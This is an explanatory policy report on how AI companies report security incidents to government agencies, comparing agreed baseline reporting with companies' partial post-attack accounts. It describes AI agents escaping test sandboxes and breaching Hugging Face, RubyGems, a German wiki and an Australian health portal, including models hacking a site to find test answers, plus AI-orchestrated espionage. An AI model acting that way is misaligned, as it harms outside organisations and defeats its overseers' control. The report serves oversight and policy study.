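# Baseline information-sharing between AI companies and government agencies after AI security incidents

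## What is baseline information-sharing, and what is a partial report?

Baseline information-sharing means that AI companies and government agencies agree in advance on what a company will tell an agency after a security incident. The agreement sets the minimum facts to report, the deadline, who receives the report and a duty to update it. No single law or proposal has this name. The term covers US state laws, European rules, federal guidance and voluntary schemes, each of which has some of these parts. Without such an agreement, the authorities often depend on an account that the company writes afterwards, choosing when to write it and what to include.

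An agency needs certain facts early, and the company holds them. Suppose an attacker has used an AI model to break into several businesses. To warn the remaining targets, an agency has to know whom the attacker went after, how the attacker got in and whether the attack is still going on. It also wants the indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Much of this may be in the AI company's logs. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, observed that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in the hours after an incident the laboratory has the fastest access to the technical evidence, but also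 commercial and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story too soon.

The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines the category differently. "State agency" means any government body that receives or acts on reports, whether it is national, part of a single US state's government, or supranational, like the European AI Office.

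### What counts as an AI security incident

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, someone uses an AI system to attack something else, or an AI system itself gains access or acts without authorization.

An AI system can be the target, the tool or the source of a security incident. It is the target when a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is the tool when a government hacking team runs its operations through several accounts with an AI provider. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, gives this example. An AI system was the source in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, as *When Reporting an AI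 Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts.

The company's role and what it can tell an agency differ in each case. A developer whose weights were stolen is a victim and may know as little about the attack as any other hacked firm. When a customer misuses a model, the developer can see the customer's account and prompts, but often not what happened inside the victim's network. When the developer's own agent breaks out, the developer may have a nearly complete record of what the agent did, but it also has the most to lose from a full report because its own controls failed.

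Official vocabularies categorize incidents differently. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories, AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject that causes harm, with the second covering both misuse and malfunction. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's term for AI.) It introduced the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.

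Under that definition, an event can be a control incident even if it harms no one and affects no one outside the company, whereas Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident required harm. However, the NSA's (2026) press release on the guidance described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, which would leave out some of the purely internal cases that the guidance includes. The word "uninstructed" also excludes actions instructed by either an operator or an attacker. If hostile text on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it delete files, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the deletion as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident, although it looks much the same to the owner of the files.

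One event can also fall into two categories. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has caused a control incident at its developer and a cybersecurity incident at the other company. But some incidents involve no hacking, as when an Anthropic model submitted visa applications on a live State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses this case to show why a definition written for computer intrusions would miss some of what AI agents do.

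A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term more narrowly for control incidents, to mean an occurrence that was not a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The legal triggers for reporting are narrower than any of these descriptions. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". An event can therefore be an AI security incident in the ordinary sense without anyone being required to report it. Arnold and Llerena note that the three state laws define "critical safety incident" identically, and they think the Hugging Face breach arguably was one.

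### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people in the field often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

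The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean an ongoing exchange in several directions that isn't triggered by a particular event. A developer might brief an agency on a new capability, or on early findings from its own attempts to break a model, because both sides expect to learn something. The exchange depends on trust, and participants stop sharing if they think the information will lead to a penalty or help a competitor.

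Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The notice goes one way, usually from company to government, and is due within a set period. A law, an order or an agreement normally creates the duty to report. Reporting is meant to keep the authority informed about what is happening and able to oversee it.

Incident response is the work of containing the damage, repairing it and recovering. It happens in real time. The company's technical, legal and security staff do most of the work, with help from outside forensic specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies.

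Baseline information-sharing combines reporting with sharing. It has the trigger, named recipient and deadline of a report, but the exchange continues after the first message, as it does in sharing. The company sends updates as it learns more, and in the fuller versions the agency sends information back, such as a warning that the same attacker has turned up elsewhere. Cybersecurity already has organizations for this, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies exchange threat information with each other and with government. Response is a separate activity, but the main reason for sharing and reporting is to support it.

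The Forum would be wary of the combination. It warns in its brief that a company will rationally share less if joining a sharing group exposes it to reporting duties. It also argues that near misses are better left to voluntary channels. The Forum's members are the firms that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest here as well as experience. Still, the problem is real, and a baseline has to avoid turning every early observation into a reportable event. One common proposal is a safe harbor, which protects a company from some penalties or liability if it reports in time and in good faith.

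Information that companies share with each other also does not automatically reach a government agency. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. As of May 2026, they had piloted this exchange only among themselves, and the Forum was still exploring what to share with governments. That month, the Forum told a NIST workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

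### How the two kinds of report differ

A baseline report is a company's notice to a government agency, with minimum contents, a deadline and a duty to update that were all set before the incident. A partial post-attack report is an account that a company publishes after the incident, with timing and contents it chose itself.

| | Baseline report | Partial post-attack report |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the contents | Lawmakers, or the parties to an agreement, before the incident | The company, after the incident |
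| When the company sends it | By a deadline, usually counted from discovery | When the company is ready |
| Who receives it | A designated agency, often in confidence | The public; an agency may get separate notice if the company chooses |
| Whether the company updates it | Yes, as a duty | Only if the company wishes |
| Whether an analyst can compare it with others | Yes, at least on the minimum facts | Only where companies happen to cover the same facts |

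A company may have legitimate reasons to give a partial report. Its investigation may be unfinished, or it may hold back a detail because it would help the next attacker or is a trade secret. A long voluntary account of an attacker's methods may also teach defenders more than a completed form would. But an agency cannot count on getting such an account, because it does not know in advance whether or when one will come, or which questions it will answer.

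OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach shows the difference between baseline information-sharing and a partial report. Arnold and Llerena do not fault the company, but they list what its voluntary summary left unknown, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took and how quickly it alerted those affected. They also point out that companies have an incentive to keep quiet, because volunteering information draws more scrutiny.

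Once there are many incidents, reports need to be comparable. If one company counts affected organizations and another counts suspended accounts, nobody can add the figures up. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier paper from a Georgetown University research center, warned that a patchwork of state initiatives and sector guidelines would probably produce inconsistent data, which is close to useless. Partly for this reason, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal hub that would take reports in a standardized form.

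Real schemes fall between the two columns. A report under the state laws has a fixed recipient and a deadline, but Arnold and Llerena read the laws as requiring little more than the date and a brief summary, so it is a minimal baseline. A baseline can also exist without a statute. Channel Dive reports that an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organizations has proposed an exchange whose members would share incident information within set periods, such as 72 hours for some notices to customers. A company could also publish its own rules, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI.

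### Detection delay and notification delay

Two delays come between an incident and an agency first learning of it. Detection delay is the time from the incident until the company discovers it. Notification delay is the time from that discovery until the company first tells an agency or a victim.

Detection delay and notification delay can differ a good deal. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and the department heard about it in early October. The detection delay was therefore roughly two months, and the notification delay was perhaps a week or two. The police complained about the whole interval, but a reporting deadline that starts at discovery limits only the notification delay. Shortening the detection delay requires better monitoring inside the company or an outsider who notices first.

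The date a company publicly discloses an incident is also separate from the date it informs an agency. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on July 21, but neither date shows when an agency first heard from either company.

### Who receives the reports

The recipients differ in what they know and in what they can do with a report:

- CISA works to protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, and issues warnings to the organizations that run them.
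- NIST writes standards and has no general power to police companies. Its AI center, known as CAISI until the administration adopted its new vocabulary and now as CAISSI, works with developers on the testing and security of advanced models.
- The NSA handles signals intelligence and the security of military and intelligence systems. Its Super Intelligence Security Center co-wrote the October guidance.
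- California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.
- In New York and Illinois, the authorities that the RAISE Act and SB 315 designate do the same for those states.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives serious-incident reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The federal part of this list is still changing. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the May workshop, still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

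### The central claim and its premises

The main argument for an agreed baseline is that it lets regulators respond faster. Responding here means limiting the damage by warning likely victims, passing indicators of compromise to other defenders, helping to contain an attack or, where the law allows, ordering a company to act. Cybersecurity Dive describes a similar hope for a planned ISAC for AI, in which companies would brief the government on threats so that federal agencies could quickly alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

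The argument has three premises, and it needs all of them.

Baseline information-sharing is meant to help agencies learn of incidents sooner than they otherwise would. Without it, an agency might still hear from the victim, from a company that volunteers the information, or from the news. The premise is that a deadline and a known recipient get information to the agency faster than those routes often enough to matter.

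An early notice that contains only a date and a one-sentence summary may not tell an agency whom to warn. But the Forum cautions that a deadline that assumes a finished root-cause analysis will produce unreliable reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with repairs. This approach assumes that some facts are both available early and sufficient for a decision.

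*Agencies can act on what they learn.* Somebody has to read the report, understand it, and have the authority and contacts to act on it. The Forum warns that requiring reports does not give agencies the capacity to respond. Arnold and Llerena worry that information could stay in a state agency with limited powers and never reach the federal officials who could use it.

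## What do companies' reports on attackers leave out?

AI companies already voluntarily publish reports on attackers who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report on a group the company labeled GTG-1002, drew criticism from security researchers and two letters from members of Congress.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days working out its extent, and published the report on November 13. By its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated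 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data.

The report has two sentences on notification. In the first, Anthropic wrote that during those ten days it notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities as it gathered usable intelligence. In the second, near the end, it wrote that it had notified "relevant authorities and industry partners".

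### What Anthropic published and what it held back

The report describes in fair detail how the attackers used the AI. It divides the campaign into six phases and describes who did what in each. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

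A defender who wanted to search a network for the same attackers would get much less from it.

| Subject | In the report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | About 30 targets of four kinds, a handful of them breached | Names, countries, the exact number of breaches |
| Timing | Detection in mid-September, ten days of investigation | When the campaign began, when Anthropic notified each party |
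| Tools | General types, such as network scanners and password crackers | The names of the tools |
| Indicators of compromise | None | Network addresses, domains, file fingerprints |
| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group | The evidence for this |
| Authorities | "Relevant authorities" | Which agencies, and what Anthropic gave them |

Without a start date, nobody outside the company can work out the detection delay.

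The lack of indicators matters more because the attackers may have kept their access. Anthropic found evidence that they had handed this access to other teams after the first break-ins. Banning their accounts stopped them from using Claude, but it would not have removed anyone already inside a network. Anthropic could warn the victims it knew about, but there may have been others, because it could see only what the attackers did through Claude.

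Anthropic also had to correct a figure in its web summary, which has the same title as the report. It first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then a day later changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". By then Mike Bell, the founder of the security company Suzu Labs, had repeated the wrong figure in an SC Media column, *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, and had used it to ask how the attackers paid for so much computing and why nobody noticed them sooner. Anthropic disclosed the correction in a note at the foot of the page, but readers of the first version would find it only if they went back. Under a baseline with a duty to update, the company would send the correction to the agency that had received the original.

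### The criticism from security researchers

In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), a University of Melbourne commentary, Toby Murray pointed out that the lab's report lacked indicators, so defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Murray contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage from CISA and its counterparts abroad that included detailed indicators.

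Kevin Beaumont, a UK security researcher, had the same complaint and added that defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

A specialist who writes under the name djnn listed what a threat report usually contains: domain names, file fingerprints, the source and date of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and recommendations. djnn found none of these in Anthropic's report, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. This is slightly harsh, since Anthropic described types of tools and gave security teams some general advice. However, a defender could not search a network for either.

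Other critics wanted evidence that the AI had done what Anthropic described. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral judge, since Meta released such models, but Anthropic's report contained little hard evidence that the company could use to answer him.

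Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, defended the report's importance in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks themselves trivial and said the news was that the AI had largely directed them. He may well be right, and that would be a good reason to publish, but knowing the AI's role doesn't help a company find out whether it is a victim.

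The attribution to China was also hard to check. Within a day of publication, Bell noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government agency had publicly backed the conclusion. He did not think this made the conclusion wrong. He also suggested legitimate reasons for the two months between detection and publication, such as working with victims and law enforcement or making sure the attackers were gone.

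Some of the evidence came out in an interview rather than in Anthropic's report. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the attackers shared infrastructure and behavior with earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets fit the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was more he could not reveal.

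Activity during office hours is weak evidence of who an attacker is, because it fits many groups and is easy to fake. Shared infrastructure is better evidence, but outsiders could not check it because Anthropic had not published any of the addresses. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a Chinese one, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. In 2025 Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. In September 2026 it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic may have changed its mind or just used looser wording.

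### The case for withholding indicators

Indicators can go out of date quickly, because attackers can move to new servers and alter their software. Anthropic later documented a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source testing tools, so fingerprints of those tools could also flag legitimate security testers. For this reason, a reader commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) wondered whether the campaign's speed and scale mattered more than its indicators.

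But an old indicator is still useful for searching past activity. If the attackers used a server in September and dropped it in October, a company that keeps its logs can still find the September connection. Murray's complaint was about this kind of search, so it still applies even if indicators go stale.

Another argument is that publication helps attackers. This is most convincing for the prompts and code samples that Easterly asked for, which other attackers could copy, and less convincing for network addresses, which don't reveal how to carry out an attack. GTG-1002 would also have known that Anthropic had found it, because Anthropic had banned its accounts. But the group could still have used a published list of addresses to learn which of its servers defenders knew about and which were safe to keep using.

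It is unclear whether Anthropic had either argument in mind. Klein told CyberScoop that the company did not want to share the indicators with the general public, but his quoted remarks do not include a reason.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic also shared the fuller details privately. Klein said the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. His list, as CyberScoop reported it, does not mention government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had coordinated with authorities, but not that it had given them the indicators. All of this comes from Anthropic, and neither the report nor the interview includes confirmation from a recipient. A chemical manufacturer with no sharing agreement would have had to rely on Anthropic to warn it directly or on a recipient to pass the indicators on.

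### Anthropic's longer report of September 2026

Anthropic's next big report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was much fuller. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to weapons development. The report is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

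This time Anthropic did publish indicators, including attackers' network addresses, domains, the identifiers of messaging groups and the names of malicious phone apps. It also named the Russian espionage group's malware and linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group already known from public reporting. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, which is close to what Easterly had wanted in 2025.

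Anthropic published indicators even for a group that rebuilt its malware automatically, so it evidently thought they had some value even if they went out of date. That makes the risk of their going out of date a weaker excuse for publishing none in 2025.

Attributions are easier to assess when a company states how confident it is. For example, Anthropic said it had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria.

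It still withheld the names of the institutions and countries in five cases of possible biological misuse. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it was not claiming they meant harm, and that naming them could expose them to harm. Readers can disagree with that reason, but they know what is missing.

In June 2026, Anthropic had also published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a broader picture than a handful of case studies. Anthropic described the September cases as its most notable and novel rather than typical, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how common such attacks are.

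On what it told authorities, the September report is only slightly more informative than the one on GTG-1002. Its introduction has a general statement that Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The wording for individual cases varies:

- After data thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, Anthropic "engaged government authorities, industry partners, and victims".
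- It shared intelligence with government authorities about an Iran-linked user who was compiling targeting information on US naval forces.
- It told "public- and private-sector partners" about a group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles.
- For a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organizations, it mentioned banning accounts and adding monitoring, but no notice to anyone.

None of these statements names an agency or says exactly when Anthropic contacted the government. The closest is in a biological case involving a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic wrote that when it finished investigating in May 2026, it shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI labs. The authorities would therefore have learned of the case roughly four months before the public did. Anthropic may also have told the government about the Chinese-speaking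 group, even though it made no specific statement about doing so, because its general statement may cover that case.

OpenAI's practice was somewhat different, at least in one report from October 2025. The Stack noted that OpenAI matched the attackers' behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives each attack technique a standard label. Defenders can use these labels to compare reports from different companies and check whether their own tools would catch a given technique. But they can't use them to tell whether a particular attacker has been in their network, as they can with an address. The same month, the cybersecurity company Volexity published both techniques and indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using AI, so there was a recent precedent for including indicators.

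### What a public report reveals about notice to agencies

Anthropic's GTG-1002 report implies that the company was in contact with some authority within about ten days of detecting the campaign. Readers cannot tell from the report which authority it was, what day it was told, what it received, or whether it acted.

Members of Congress did not seem to know much more. On November 26, 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Its letter said that the company had "reportedly" coordinated with the authorities, and cited Anthropic's own report for what they had been told. A week later, about eleven weeks after the attack was detected, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were responding and whether the attackers had targeted US agencies or contractors.

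The letters show that the published account left basic questions about notification unanswered. They don't show that the agencies were uninformed, since an agency can receive a full briefing without telling Congress, and a committee may know more than it puts in a public letter.

Axios reported that Logan Graham, who heads a team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers at the December hearing that the industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing news of AI threats. His remark suggests that Anthropic thought the existing channels could be better, but not that they had failed in this case.

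The amount of technical detail in a public report doesn't reliably show how much agencies received. In 2025, Anthropic sent indicators to some partners but published none. Agencies may have received the indicators in the 2026 report months before publication, or on the same day.

A government's actions sometimes suggest that a company shared information with it. In the same week as Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models by training on their outputs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic's report has a long section on the same practice. The agencies may have used information from Anthropic, but it could also have come from other companies or their own intelligence. To know, an outsider would need a dated notice from the company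 or a statement from an agency about what it received and when.

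## How and when did authorities learn of the 2026 incidents caused by AI models?

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The companies themselves, not customers or spies, were training, testing or using the models, so most of the evidence was in the companies' own logs. Authorities often found out weeks or months later, from the victim, the company or the news. In several cases, nobody has published the date any agency learned of the incident.

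### The Hugging Face breach

The best documented incident is the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Democrat who has pressed OpenAI for its records, wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

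Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended. The company had detected the attack with its own monitoring and had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but it did not name the agents' owner.

OpenAI first published a full timeline of its side in a technical report on August 26. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those logins, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

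Each company therefore had part of the information needed to identify the machine. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on July 17, sharing it then might have let OpenAI recognize the machine as its own three days sooner.

Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who mocked OpenAI for describing the incident as a partnership. She said Hugging Face caught an intruder and then found out it was OpenAI. She was right that Hugging Face stopped the attack without help, but OpenAI's call on July 20 let the two companies identify the source.

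OpenAI (2026) gave no date for the breakout or for its own discovery in its first account. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, but readers could not tell that the breach had started eight days earlier. The rest came out over the next five weeks:

- On July 28 OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers.
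- In early August OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had compromised one of its own internal systems before they reached Hugging Face, as described in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).
- On August 26 it disclosed the warnings it had received before the breach.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures at the end of July. OpenAI could not have disclosed some of its later details sooner, because it was still reconstructing what the agents had done. But on July 21 it already knew when its alert had gone off and which agencies, if any, it had called.

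OpenAI's early warnings show that there was something to report by late May 2026. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

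On July 6, OpenAI told one outsider about at least part of the July 5 compromise by reporting the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Companies have an established routine for reporting flaws to software makers, and OpenAI followed it. It seems to have had no similar routine for telling an agency that its models had taken over a server. The takeover would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026, which did not exist yet.

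Hugging Face had also been a target before July. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, though it had no evidence linking this to the July breach. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported similar findings by outside investigators.

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. They examined activity from July 7 to 13 according to Fortune (2026), or from June 26 to July 13 according to Casar and Mission Local. Neither period includes the May activity. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their work therefore can't establish when OpenAI should have alerted somebody.

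### Which authorities OpenAI told about Hugging Face

Hugging Face went to law enforcement itself. It called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the hack, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story had "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were.

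It is harder to establish whom OpenAI told. Its July 21 post named no authority. On July 23, the FBI declined to tell Combs whether OpenAI had informed federal officials, and neither OpenAI nor the National Cyber Director's office had answered. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statement gave no date and named no agency.

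A White House official said the president's science adviser had been briefed on the breach, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, but it is not clear who gave the briefing. In August, Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. OpenAI replied on August 31, and Casar wrote back that OpenAI had not named any agency in its reply.

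OpenAI may well have told the FBI or another agency promptly, but the published record is also consistent with OpenAI telling them only after its announcement.

Other officials worked from public information. On August 4, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records, basing their concerns on "facts already in the public record". Members of the House Homeland Security Committee also relied on public reporting when they asked for a briefing, according to a press release from the committee's Democrats. In California, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, said at an August 10 hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law.

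### RubyGems and the German website

In May, OpenAI's agents apparently attacked RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. According to The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026), the first junk package appeared on May 5, and more than 2,000 others followed by May 12. The registry froze new sign-ups for four days.

The people who ran RubyGems noticed the attack quickly but didn't know where it came from. One of them called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026).

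Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the attack to OpenAI. They inferred this from the public packages alone, without the models' logs, but the inference is a good one. Many packages had "oai" in their names or contact details, and they fetched the same kind of material as a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title about their findings, found the similarity in fetched material the most convincing evidence.

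OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack, according to the researchers. It is unknown whether OpenAI had told any regulator. Willison thought that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs or had found it and kept quiet, and that both explanations were bad.

The agents tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later. A warning in May could have led RubyGems to find the flaw sooner. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the attempts had succeeded, but OpenAI's logs might have shown this.

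The agents that OpenAI did confirm as its own had taken over an abandoned German website in the spring and used it as a message board. They left nearly 20,000 posts there, according to a September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the European AI Office, found them.

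The hijacking of a German website is the clearest case of a formal report to a regulator. On September 7, days after the story broke, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The spokesperson did not disclose exactly when OpenAI sent it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission may have known before the public did, or OpenAI may have filed only after the researchers published.

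### The Australian health portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that pays out benefits. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Some of the files were not public, and CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

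Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) pieces together the sequence from press reports and OpenAI's statement:

- In mid-August, OpenAI found the access while going through older training and testing records after the Hugging Face breach.
- On September 10, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox.
- On September 11, someone at the agency read the email. Staff checked that inbox once a day.
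- On September 15, Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency.
- On September 22, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.

The government made the breach public on September 24, Australian time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about how long OpenAI had taken, according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI also seems to have missed a better opportunity to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

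OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Getting the facts right is a respectable reason to wait, but the email did not need four weeks of work. It identified the affected page and a data file and outlined how the agent got in. OpenAI could probably have sent most of that in August.

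Meanwhile, OpenAI was answering questions from Congress. A footnote in its August 31 reply to US congressman Casar acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. If the footnote covered the June 18 breach, Casar had been given a hint of it ten days before OpenAI told Australia.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the British test

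On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. In each, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore (2026), an Anthropic model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised systems at an outside organization. Casar also wrote to Anthropic, which replied on August 24. His office complained that the company had not answered a question about whether it disclosed such events to any government body or affected party. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) also asked for Anthropic's internal rules on when to report incidents to the government.

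At some point, the European Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the hacking incidents, according to *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI*, from the headline service Newsquawk. It is not clear who made contact first.

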